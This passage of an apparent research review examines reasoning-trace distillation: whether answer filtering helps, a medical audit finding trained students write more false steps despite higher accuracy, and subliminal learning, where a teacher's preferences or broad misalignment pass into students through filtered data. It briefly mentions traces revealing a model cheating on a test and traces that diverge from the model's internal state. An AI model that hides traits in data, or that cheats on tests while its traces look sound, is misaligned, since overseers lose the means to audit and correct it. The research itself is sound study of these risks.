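Guha and colleagues concluded that filtering was not worth the lost samples. The result is weaker evidence about answer filtering, because none of the listed filters ran tests or used a program to match answers against a key. For code and science, GPT-4o-mini judged R1's answers from the question alone. Kim and colleagues found that a judge weaker than the model it grades tends to reject correct answers to questions it could not solve itself.

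Differences between training runs also make the filtering results harder to interpret. In an earlier step, the researchers had trained students on 31,600 answers, with sixteen per question. The random half in the filtering experiment used nearly the same recipe, with about eight answers per question and twice as many questions. The two versions scored 41.3 and 39.8 on code data, 40.1 and 41.6 on mathematics, and 36.2 and 36.5 on science. The 1.5-point gaps on code and mathematics are in opposite directions, so they are probably noise, and they are as large as most of the filter effects in the table.

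One filter, which removed answers with any paragraph over 750 words, was clearly harmful. Students trained on the filtered code data scored 9.5 points lower than those trained on the random half. Filtering the mathematics data left mathematics scores almost unchanged but cut the average programming score from 14.9 to 5.7. DeepSeek had applied a similar rule to the data for its distilled students.

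Panigrahi and colleagues trained students with 1 to 3 billion parameters on all sixteen answers to each question, without checking any of the answers. They report that, to their surprise, filtering by correctness did not significantly affect their results.

### Students trained only on wrong answers

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, ran a more extreme test. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems with its long reasoning mode turned off. A checking program marked 22,222 solutions correct and 25,778 incorrect. For each of four student models, the researchers trained one copy on the correct solutions and another on the incorrect ones. They averaged each copy's scores over five mathematics benchmarks.

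| Student | Before training | Correct traces only | Wrong traces only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

When a second set of runs with a different training loss is included, the students trained only on wrong traces reached 97.7% of the other students' accuracy and 94.7% of their improvement. The pattern held with a Gemma teacher, with science questions as training data, and on tests of general knowledge, science and programming.

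The comparison slightly favours the wrong traces, because that set is 16% larger and contains more traces from hard problems, which the teacher fails most often. The gap between right and wrong traces might be wider if both sets covered the same problems. The researchers also did not train a student on all 48,000 solutions together, so they did not directly measure the effect of filtering.

One experiment tested mixtures of correct and wrong traces, for the case where correct traces are scarce. With only 512 correct traces, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4. Adding 2,560 wrong traces raised its score to 26.4. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew towards 5,120. Training always ran for 15 passes over the data, so adding the 2,560 wrong traces also gave the model about six times as many updates. Training for longer on the 512 correct traces, or adding 2,560 correct traces instead,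 would show how much of the gain came from the wrong traces. However, a developer in this situation has no more correct traces to add and has already paid for the wrong ones.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found something similar with a stronger teacher and longer traces. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and another on the same number of traces with wrong answers. They also damaged the correct traces in different ways and trained a student on each version.

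| Training data | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| Two-thirds of the steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| Two-thirds of the steps deleted | 53.5 |
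| Unrelated steps inserted, at the same rate | 52.0 |

Disrupting the order of the reasoning did far more harm than including false numbers, and the researchers conclude that a trace's structure matters more than its content.

They describe the loss from wrong answers as small, at 3.2 points. But training on correct traces gained only 9.6 points, so the student trained on wrong traces lost a third of the improvement, much more than in Yu and colleagues' experiment. However, about three-quarters of the 3.2 points come from AIME 2024, where the student solved 9 problems instead of 12, and a difference of three problems is weak evidence in either direction.

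### Evidence that filtering helps

The OpenThoughts project began by filtering. Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* describes an earlier data set, for which DeepSeek-R1 answered 173,000 questions. Tests checked the code, and a language model checked the mathematics against a reference solution. About 114,000 answers passed. The team trained one 32-billion-parameter student on the verified answers and another on all 173,000. It reports that keeping the failed answers can harm performance, although the student trained on all the answers still did well compared with other models of its size.

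Here the student trained on filtered data beat the one trained on the whole unfiltered set, despite having a third less data. None of the filters in the later experiment clearly did this. This filter was also better, because it used tests and reference solutions. But the team trained only one student on each set, and one run used 32 processors while the other used 384, so their training settings may have differed.

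The team also compared a language model with Math-Verify, a strict matching program, for checking mathematics answers. The language model kept more answers, and the data it kept produced better students. This fits Xin's finding that Math-Verify rejects many correct answers because of their formatting. In this comparison, raising φ improved the student.

Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning*, introduced a benchmark called DC-CoT for comparing ways of preparing distillation data. The student was Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the traces for seven text tasks, including school science, grade-school mathematics and logic about dates. The student averaged 41.8 when trained on all the traces and 44.7 when trained only on those with correct answers. The score rose on all seven tasks, and each figure is the mean of three runs. A model acting as judge gave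 41.0, so it did not help, although the researchers recommend it for several kinds of task. (The baseline labelled "no selection" in their results, at 42.8, repeats the scores of a student trained without any reasoning, so 41.8 is the fairer comparison.)

At first sight this is the clearest evidence for answer filtering. But the student scored 45.9 before any training when the researchers asked it to reason step by step, so all of these training sets made it worse. The researchers also varied the amount of unfiltered data on four of the tasks, and less was better:

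| Training data | Average over four tasks |
|---|---|
| All traces | 49.3 |
| Correct answers only | 53.3 |
| 75% of the questions, unfiltered | 58.0 |
| 50% of the questions, unfiltered | 65.3 |
| 25% of the questions, unfiltered | 64.5 |

Removing a quarter of the data without checking any answers improved the student's accuracy more than removing the wrong answers did. The filter could have helped just because the training data was harmful and the filter left less of it. Only a comparison with a random subset of the same size could rule this out.

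Outside text, the results were mixed. Answer filtering raised the score on CLEVR, a test of reasoning about images, from 54.0 to 67.6. It lowered the score on WebArena, where a model carries out tasks on websites, from 22.8 to 14.7.

Mahdavi and colleagues' 2026 hint-splicing experiment gives slight support for filtering. A student trained on 768 correct unaided traces did about as well as one trained on all 2,500, correct and incorrect. Filtering removed more than two-thirds of the training text with no visible loss of accuracy, though training on a random 768 traces might have worked equally well.

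### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may be noise around a small effect. A reasonable first guess is that the harm from wrong traces is proportional to their share of the data. Students trained only on wrong traces scored about 1 point lower in Yu and colleagues' main experiment and 3.2 points lower in Li and Cao's. On that assumption, if a third of the traces are wrong, as in the Bespoke Labs data, a perfect filter would gain 0.3 to 1.1 points. Most of these studies could not detect a gain that small, and doubling the data raised scores by up to 2.4 points in the OpenThoughts experiment.

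OpenThoughts includes both a random half and the full set, so comparing them measures how much accuracy the student loses by training on less data. The loss was clear for code and science and negligible for mathematics. The design does not show whether verification also lowered accuracy by removing hard questions.

Two results from Yu and colleagues suggest that losing questions need not matter much. When they varied the number of problems from 500 to 16,000 and kept the number of sampled traces roughly fixed, the students' scores barely changed. They also trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base only on the 444 and 643 problems, respectively, that each model already solved at least seven times out of eight. These students improved almost as much as those trained on 3,000 random problems.

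Kajitsuka and colleagues, by contrast, found that dropping correct examples lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.6 points. Their tasks each had about a hundred training questions or fewer, while Yu and colleagues used tens of thousands of traces. Dropping correct examples probably hurts accuracy more when the data set is small.

Li and Cao's experiment with corrupted digits shows how a student can learn from data full of errors when those errors average out. When 70% of digits are random, a given position still holds the right digit 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus a tenth of the replaced 70%), and each of the nine wrong digits appears 7% of the time. The right digit is about five times as common as any wrong one, so a student that learned these proportions and chose the most probable digit would still be right. When every digit is random, all ten are equally common, so the student can't learn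 which one is right. This matches the results, which held up at 70% and collapsed at 100%.

Most tokens in real traces with wrong answers are also correct. Yu and colleagues print a solution to a problem that asks for the product of 8/4, 12/8, 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. The solution correctly cancels nearly all the terms, but starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2 instead of 502. An answer filter would discard the whole solution because of that one index. Each trace has hundreds of tokens, whereas each example in Feng and colleagues' theorem has a single label, so the theorem's breakdown point, which seems to rule out learning from data that are 100% wrong, may not apply to traces whose final answers are all wrong.

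Errors from a misconception would not average out. If the researchers had replaced 7 with 1 in 70% of cases, the wrong digit would have been more common than the right one. Neither group tested such errors separately. A developer could use the measures from Deng and colleagues to split the wrong traces into those with scattered answers and those that repeat one answer, then train a student on each set.

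Yu and colleagues' behavioural hypothesis is that distillation mainly teaches a student to use what it already knows in long, organised solutions, and supplies few new facts. One piece of evidence is that Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13% of the training problems before training, 36.4% after training on correct traces, and 34.6% after training on wrong ones. A student that had memorised the wrong answers would have got worse on those problems.

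The researchers also measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this rate was 50.5% before training and rose only to 57.5% after training on correct traces and 56.1% after training on wrong ones. The accuracy of a single attempt rose much more, from 6.9% to about 26%. So most of the gain came from the model more reliably reaching answers it could already reach occasionally.

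Most of these students were base models, which have had little or no training in answering questions, so they had much of the procedure to learn. A student that already reasons well has less to gain from the form of a trace, and the trace's content may matter more. The evidence on answer-conditioned traces also fits the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on traces that all had correct answers but often announced them early, and its MATH-500 score fell by 16 points. This flawed procedure reduced accuracy far more than wrong answers did in the experiments above, though the students are too different for a direct comparison.

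The hypothesis and the averaging of slips predict many of the same results, and these experiments do not fully distinguish between them. The test on easy problems comes closest because students improved without seeing new kinds of problems, but it used only correct traces.

**Weak teachers and short traces.** The main teacher in Yu and colleagues' experiment had 4 billion parameters, and its solutions averaged 1,337 tokens. When they switched on its long reasoning mode, which produced traces of about 9,000 tokens, the accuracy gap between training on correct traces and training on wrong ones was 0.5 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter student and 2.1 points for the 4-billion-parameter one. With a Gemma teacher and short traces, the gaps were 0.6 and 0.1 points. Together with the 3.2-point gap in Li and Cao's experiment, these results hint that wrong traces reduce accuracy more when the traces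 are longer and the student is larger, but three or four noisy differences cannot establish this. Yu and colleagues have not tried much larger teachers.

**Noisy keys and checkers.** A checker that rejects correct answers puts good traces into the "wrong" pile, which makes that pile look less harmful than it is. Suppose the program that sorted Yu and colleagues' solutions rejected 10% of correct answers, close to the rate that *Checking the Checkers* reports for one such program. Then about 2,500 of the 25,778 traces marked wrong were right, which would shrink the measured gap by roughly a tenth, from 1.1 points to 1.0. Errors of this size cannot hide a large effect. They matter more when a developer relies on the filter, because every correct trace it rejects is lost to training, and the Bespoke Labs comparison of checkers suggests that this loss lowers the student's accuracy.

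### Where wrong traces could still do harm

These experiments do not show that wrong traces are harmless, even for mathematics. Yu and colleagues point out that many of their wrong traces were nearly correct, because a competent teacher wrote them and made a local mistake. They limit their conclusion to flaws of that kind, so it does not cover traces whose reasoning is incoherent.

Average accuracy is also a poor way to find a misconception. If a teacher's false rule affects one test question in a hundred, a student that learns the rule perfectly loses at most one percentage point, which is less than the difference between two similar training runs in the OpenThoughts experiment. A developer who cares about that type of question has to test it separately.

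The results may differ in subjects that depend on factual knowledge. A student has seen the correct answer to 2 + 1 many times, so a few thousand traces with errors like "2 + 1 = 4" are unlikely to change how it does arithmetic. It may have seen little or nothing about the dose of an uncommon drug or the deadline for a particular legal appeal, so it could more easily learn a false statement about them. None of these studies tested this. The closest is Yu and colleagues' experiment with science questions, in which Qwen3-4B-Base scored 36.4 on GPQA after training on wrong traces and 34.8 after training on correct ones. But GPQA's questions differ from those in the training set, so a student could learn dozens of false facts from its traces without scoring lower. Detecting them would require testing the student on the facts that the teacher got wrong.

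## Errors in the student's reasoning that accuracy does not show

A test of final answers can also miss false statements that the student makes up rather than learns from a teacher. These errors may not affect someone who uses only the answer, but they matter to a doctor who reads the trace to see why the model ruled out a diagnosis, or to a developer who plans to train the next model on the trace.

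### An audit of medical reasoning

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, measured the problem in medicine, with Qwen3-8B as the student and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher. The training questions came from MedQA, a multiple-choice set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers collected two traces that reached the correct option for each of 10,178 questions. When the teacher failed five times in a row, they showed it the correct option and asked it to reason towards that. These answer-conditioned traces made up 870 of the 20,356, or 4.3%.

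Training improved the student on the usual measures. On 1,273 new questions, its accuracy with greedy decoding rose from 72.9% to 76.3%. Its accuracy when using the most common of 64 answers to each question rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the student's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.096 to 0.034.

The researchers then split one of the 64 traces for each question into steps. They gave each step separately to a judge, Kimi-K2.6, with only the question and the correct answer, so a persuasive argument around a false step could not hide it. The prompt told the judge to ignore tone and confidence and to label the facts in the step as correct, wrong or uncertain. The error rates below leave out the uncertain steps.

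| | Student before training | Student after training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of 64 answers is right | 74.7% | 84.1% | – |
| Steps the judge flagged as wrong | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Flagged steps per trace | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Steps clinician 1 flagged | 22.8% | 35.8% | 4.4% |
| Steps clinician 2 flagged | 23.7% | 36.6% | 8.3% |

The trained student wrote shorter traces, with 7.0 steps on average instead of 8.8, but more of those steps were wrong.

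In one example, the student chose the right option both before and after training, and each time it also wrote a step about a wrong option. The original student's step was correct, but the trained student confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

The two clinicians independently labelled the same 450 steps, 150 from each model, without knowing which model had written a step or what the judge had decided. They agreed on 81.6% of the labels. Both flagged fewer steps than the judge did, but both found a rise of about 13 points and flagged the teacher's steps least often. Most of the trained student's flagged steps contained medically false or clinically critical errors (48 of the 53 flagged by one clinician and 54 of the 56 flagged by the other).

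A reader would have had little warning of the added errors, because the trained student used cautious words such as "may" and "likely" about as often as before. In both versions, steps with such words were 23 to 25 points more likely to be wrong than steps without them, but the error rate had risen for both kinds of step.

### Why the answers improved anyway

Most of the gain came from questions that the student could already answer some of the time. Jiang and colleagues ranked the four options on each question by how often the untrained student had picked them in 64 attempts. The right option ranked second on 196 questions. Training raised that option's share of the picks by an average of 28 percentage points, and 123 of these questions changed from wrong to right. The untrained student had never picked the right option on 48 questions, and only 7 of those changed to right. Across all questions,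 159 changed from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong.

This agrees with Yu and colleagues' hypothesis that distillation mainly teaches a student to make better use of knowledge it already has. Part of the gain also depends on voting. The chance that a single sampled answer was right rose only from 71.4% to 76.2%, about half the gain in the 64-vote score.

The student needs only a small shift in probability among four letters to choose the right option, but it needs many separate facts to write a sound trace, and the final letter depends on few of them. A false statement about an option the student would have rejected anyway does not change the answer. On the 196 questions where accuracy improved most, the share of flagged steps also rose by 19.3 percentage points.

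There is also more direct evidence that a model can write wrong steps and still answer correctly. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine open models, some of them distilled. At each step they estimated from the model's internal activations whether it had settled on the correct answer, and compared this with whether the text had stated that answer. The two matched at only 61.9% of steps. In most of the mismatches, the internal estimate had stopped changing while the model went on writing out its deliberation. Replacing the text of such steps with other text did not change accuracy.

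### Errors the student inherits and errors it adds

An inherited error is one the student learned from the teacher's traces, and an added error is one the student makes that the traces did not teach.

The rates in the audit suggest that most of the trained student's errors were not inherited from its teacher. If the student had learned to write like its teacher, errors included, about 17% of its steps would have been wrong, down from 30.6% before training. Instead, the rate rose to 50.3%. Some of those errors must have predated training, and others appeared as the student learned to write like an expert without learning all the facts an expert would need.

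A filter that removed every false statement from the teacher's traces could therefore have prevented only a minor part of the student's reasoning errors. This is an inference from overall rates. The researchers did not trace individual errors to the training data or train a student on traces with verified steps. A student could also repeat one of the teacher's false statements more often than the teacher did.

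The researchers retrained the student without the 4.3% of traces written with the answer in view and compared the two students on 500 questions. The average rise in flagged steps per question fell from 16.0 points to 11.8. About a quarter of the rise therefore came from a small group of traces that an answer filter would accept, which is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that such traces are unusually harmful. The retrained student was still slightly more accurate than the original one.

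Answer filtering works no better on the student's own output. On the 784 questions where the student's audited traces reached the right option both before and after training, the judge flagged 22.1% of the steps before training and 37.5% after. If a developer used the trained student as the next teacher and kept only its traces with correct answers, the judge would flag 40.5% of the steps, compared with 50.3% without the filter.

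### A test with flawless training data

The word-problem experiment by Puduppully and colleagues comes closest to testing a perfect filter, because their model trained only on valid traces and so had no errors to copy. Even so, the model produced invalid traces more often as the problems got harder.

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (the most in training) | 98.8% | 0.5% |
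| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

On the hardest problems, 377 correct answers came with traces that looked fine by themselves but used a wrong quantity. In 234 of these, the wrong quantity or the resulting value happened to equal the right one. For example, one trace should have added 7 to the number of an owl's organs but added it to the number of its cells, and both numbers were zero. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero kept the mistake from affecting the answer. Checking only the arithmetic would have missed all of these errors.

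On the hardest problems, training for twice as long raised the share of correct answers that had valid traces only from 68% to 71%. Correct answers with invalid traces arise mainly when the questions are harder than those in training, which can easily happen after a developer releases a model.

The researchers also trained models on deliberately damaged traces. Models trained on traces from other problems answered 82% of problems in the training range correctly without ever writing a valid trace. Most of those problems needed no written work, since a model trained without traces scored 88%. A more informative result came from a model trained on traces with the first tenth of their sentences scrambled. It scored as well as the original model, even on the hardest problems. It was using the rest of the trace to compute the answer, but no trace it wrote was a valid solution.

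The models had 124 million parameters and the problems were artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about larger models. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, found a similar separation in language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters that answered questions about short texts. They trained the models on traces deliberately built to be right or wrong, each followed by the correct answer. Wrong traces did not consistently lower accuracy, and correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems.

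### How true statements can teach false ones

Two groups have studied how a student can learn to write false statements from training text that is true, although neither used reasoning traces.

The first explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the student to state facts it does not know. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split ordinary chat responses into separate claims and tested whether Qwen3-4B could recall each one before fine-tuning. They made versions of the training data in which the model already knew all, half or none of the claims it could be tested on. After fine-tuning, the models wrote short biographies of 500 people, and a fact-checking system compared the claims in them with Wikipedia.

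| Claims in the training data that the model already knew | Claims in its biographies that were supported | Biographies it declined to write |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51.8% | 214 |
| Half | 39.5% | 13 |
| None | 39.1% | 4 |

Training on a mix of half unknown claims did as much harm as training on only unknown ones. The student trained on known claims was more reliable, but partly because it declined to answer far more often. It also wrote fewer correct claims overall.

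The second explanation is that learning new facts damages old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on other facts it knew before training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new ones. Accuracy did not fall this way when they left out the unknown facts. Penalizing drift from an earlier copy of the model reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts.

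If either explanation holds for medical traces, filtering could still help, but the developer would have to check that the teacher's statement is true and also, as Becker and colleagues do, that the student can support it. The same trace could then be suitable for one student and unsuitable for another.

Another cause is that fine-tuning on traces only trains the student to continue the teacher's text, so it gets no practice in continuing after its own mistakes. Tang and Yang (2026) describe this problem, known as exposure bias, in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*. Their experiments used on-policy distillation, where the student does train on its own text. The student learned the teacher's method for combining facts, scoring 79% on new kinds of problem compared with under 1% for a control, but it correctly answered only 13% of simple questions about the teacher's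 new facts. Much more of the factual knowledge transferred with a training objective closer to ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments show that a student can learn the form of a teacher's reasoning without its facts, but not that this always happens.

### Which students and which subjects

Jiang and colleagues repeated the medical audit with other teachers, students and tests. The first three rows below use the most common of 64 answers to each question, and the rest use a single answer.

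| Student and test | Accuracy before → after | Flagged steps before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 74.7 → 84.1 | 30.6 → 50.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with a weaker teacher, MedQA | 74.7 → 78.8 | 30.6 → 41.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 78.9 → 86.8 | 31.5 → 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8 → 84.2 | 22.8 → 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8 → 73.6 | 31.2 → 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6 → 67.6 | 56.5 → 49.1 |
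| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA (medical exams) | 59.6 → 59.4 | 32.2 → 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedBullets5 (clinical cases) | 53.4 → 57.4 | 65.5 → 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.4 → 92.6 | 6.7 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.6 → 94.6 | 9.2 → 8.6 |

The weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, belongs to the student's own family. It improved the student's accuracy less, and its traces did about half as much damage, even though it had seen the answer for 11% of them. The two larger students also lost less than the 8-billion-parameter one. Both results fit the idea that the damage depends on how far the teacher's knowledge exceeds the student's, but the audit did not measure that gap.

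Among the medical results, only Mistral-7B improved in both its answers and its reasoning steps. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the traces taught it basic competence because it started out so weak. The improvement in its steps is uncertain, because the judge left 14.9% of them unlabeled after training and almost none before. If all the unlabeled steps were wrong, the improvement would disappear.

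On GSM8K, the flagged share also rose, though by much less. The teacher's solutions had a larger share of flagged steps than the untrained student's (8.8% against 6.7%), so some of the rise could have come from the teacher. On ARC, there was little room for improvement, and the explanations were short and closely tied to the answer. The change there was about one point, and its direction depended on whether the researchers averaged over steps or over questions.

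Jiang and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest when a short answer comes with a long explanation that checking the answer does little to verify, and when the student is capable enough to imitate an expert but lacks some of the expert's knowledge. They tested this only in medicine, but law and other fields that depend on specialised facts could have the same problem.

### Objections

Given the same instructions, the judges disagreed about how many steps were wrong. After training, the share of steps flagged as wrong rose from 30.6% to 50.3% with Kimi-K2.6 as judge, from 18.2% to 26.0% with Hunyuan-A13B, and from 9.7% to 17.3% with GLM-4-32B. Jiang and colleagues therefore rely only on the comparison between the student before and after training, which showed a rise with every judge. The two smaller judges provide weak support because they left more than half of the steps unlabelled.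 If all those steps were correct, the rises would shrink to 0.25 and 1.6 percentage points. The evidence for a rise therefore comes mainly from Kimi-K2.6 and the two clinicians.

Style may also affect a judge's verdicts, because the trained student wrote smoother and more confident prose. It did affect GLM-4-32B, whose verdicts showed a rise of 14.3 points under an ordinary prompt and 7.7 when it was told to ignore tone. To test whether style also affected Kimi-K2.6, the researchers had the original student's steps rewritten as fluent prose and the trained student's steps as numbered outlines. A gap of 18.6 points remained.

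Seeing the correct answer could lead the judge to mark down a step merely for considering another option. When the researchers hid the answer, the flagged share on 500 questions still rose from 28.8% to 46.2%. For steps that proposed or weighed diagnoses, the error rate doubled from 31.1% to 61.8% with the answer visible, but rose only from 33.2% to 43.3% with it hidden, an increase that could be due to chance.

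Another objection is that a written step may not record what the model computed, so a false step does not prove bad reasoning. Jiang and colleagues accept this and say they audited the text because people read and reuse it. They also tested whether the student had settled on its answer before writing the trace, by asking for an answer before the first step and after each later one. The trained student gave its eventual answer a lower probability at the start than the original student did (0.64 against 0.75) and settled on it later, so this explanation does not fit.

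The objection is stronger for people who monitor traces for unsafe behaviour. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) distinguishes a faithful trace, which reflects what shaped the answer, from a monitorable one, which lets a monitor detect a particular behaviour. A trace could contain false medical claims and still reveal that a model was cheating on a test. Neither the medical audit nor the grade-school study tested a monitor. Puduppully and colleagues conclude more narrowly that traces that are reliable on familiar tasks may be less reliable on harder ones, even when the model has no incentive to hide anything.

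### The audit to add

A developer can run a step-level audit alongside the usual accuracy tests:

1. **Collect traces from three models.** Use the same few hundred questions for the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher. Include questions harder than those in the training data.
2. **Judge each step separately.** Split all traces by the same rule, hide which model wrote them, and tell the judge to ignore tone. Repeat part of the audit with the correct answer hidden. At the trace lengths in the medical audit, 500 questions would need about 11,000 judgments.
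3. **Compare the student with itself on each question.** Jiang and colleagues' intervals were about 2.4 points either side of the estimate with 500 questions, and would be nearly 4 with 200. Report the average over steps as well as the average over questions, along with the share of uncertain steps.
4. **Report correct answers separately.** These are the traces that readers are most likely to trust and that an answer filter would pass on to the next model.
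5. **Have experts label a sample from each model.** In the medical audit, 450 steps were enough to confirm the direction of the change and to show that the judge's rates were too high by the clinicians' standard.
6. **Challenge correct answers.** Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained a student to predict the products of chemical reactions, first on a teacher's traces and then on its own correct ones. Its accuracy rose from 1.2% to 42.8%. When they told it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, its accuracy fell by 3.7 points after the first stage and 9.2 points after the last.
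7. **Find out where the wrong steps came from.** Search the training traces for the same false claim, and check whether the untrained student also makes it.

For the last step, a developer who can run the teacher can also use the method in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which computes how probable each sentence in the trained student's output is under the teacher, the original student and the trained student. A sentence probably came from the teacher if the teacher gives it a much higher probability than the original student does, and from the original student if the reverse is true. If those two models give it similar probabilities and the trained student gives it a much higher one, training has strengthened something that both models already did.

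Liu and colleagues applied this method to all sentences, not only false ones, so using it only on flagged steps would be new. It can also mislead, because earlier errors in a student's trace may be the only reason the teacher assigns high probability to the next false sentence. Searching the training data is a useful second check.

The right fix depends on where the errors came from. If the student inherited them from a teacher, the developer needs a better filter or a different teacher. If the student added them, the developer can remove claims that the student cannot recall, limit how far training changes the model, or use a larger student. If none of these lowers the error rate, the developer can still release the answers, but should not present the traces as explanations or use them as training data without checking their steps.

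## Teacher traits that pass through a filter

A careful enough judge can find a false step because it is written in the trace. A student can also pick up a teacher's preferences and bad habits, even when they leave no sign that a judge could identify. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

If a teacher's preference slightly changes every trace it writes, filtering that teacher's traces cannot lower the share that carry it.

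### Owls and numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The teacher is a language model with a system prompt saying that it loves a certain animal. The researchers ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers, then discard any reply that contains anything else. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining replies, without the system prompt, and ask it to name its favourite animal.

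*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the results. Students of a teacher that preferred owls chose the owl 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Preferences also passed through computer code and reasoning traces for mathematics problems, though the strength varied by animal. When Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to be broadly misaligned, students trained on its number sequences also became misaligned, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

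Transfer depended on the teacher and student having the same base model, or at least closely matched behaviour. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this, and for a squared-error loss the argument takes a few lines. Suppose the teacher is the base model, with parameters θ₀, after one small training step of size ε in the direction *u* that most reduces the loss for the trait. On any input *x*, its output differs from the base model's by about ε*J<sub>x</sub>u*, where *J<sub>x</sub>* holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. A student that also starts at θ₀ and takes a small step of size η to match the teacher's output moves by ηε*J<sub>x</sub>*ᵀ*J<sub>x</sub>u*. Its loss on the trait then changes by about

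$$\Delta L_{\text{trait}} \approx -\eta\varepsilon\, u^\top J_x^\top J_x u = -\eta\varepsilon\,\lVert J_x u\rVert^2 \le 0$$

The right-hand side is the negative of a square, so the step cannot make the student less like the teacher on the trait, whatever *x* is about. If the student starts from other parameters, its derivatives differ from the teacher's, the expression is no longer a square, and the step can make the student more or less like the teacher. The theorem covers one small step and a fine-tuned teacher, and it does not give the size of the effect, which could be zero.

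In ordinary distillation, the teacher is usually larger than the student, so they cannot have the same parameters. The original result therefore applies most directly to methods in which a model learns from its own traces, such as STaR.

### Faithful paraphrases

Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences, which are more typical training data than lists of numbers. They fixed the meaning of each sentence in advance so that the teacher controlled only the wording. The teacher was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, with a system prompt expressing love for an animal. It paraphrased 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals. A judge model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and contained no words related to the animal. They fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases and compared it with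 a copy trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the prompt.

| Animal | Rise in preference, unrelated sentences | Rise, sentences hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (could be chance) | – |
| Elephant | 2.6 | – |
| Wolf | 2.1 | – |

For the last column, the teacher paraphrased sentences such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures". The student's preference for dolphins rose almost as much as before. Paraphrases of the same sentences by the neutral teacher had no clear effect, so text about dolphins alone does not explain the rise.

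A second judge model rejected about 2% of the accepted paraphrases, and a manual check of those it flagged found that the teacher had softened or reversed the hostility in fewer than 0.5% of cases. But nobody checked the full set of paraphrases by hand, and only two of the five animals showed a strong effect. Paraphrasing also gives a model little reason to express opinions, so hostile text might block the transfer in a task that asked for them.

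The experiment matters for repaired data because a model that rewrites a trace is also a teacher. If a developer has one model edit another's solutions and checks only that the meaning is unchanged, the editing model's traits may enter the data.

### Ten generations

Developers sometimes train a student and then use it as the next teacher. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten such steps. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that named the owl and had it write 30,000 continuations of number lists. A filter kept only digits and punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on what was left, had it write the next set of numbers, and repeated the process. They ran three separate chains.

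The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Their students did so in 55.6% of answers after one step and 21.1% after ten, while the base model did so in none of 300 answers. Most of the drop came at the first step, and the rate then fell slowly. The filter did not select on the trait, so it had no effect like the pull that Yi and colleagues found in their verifier loops.

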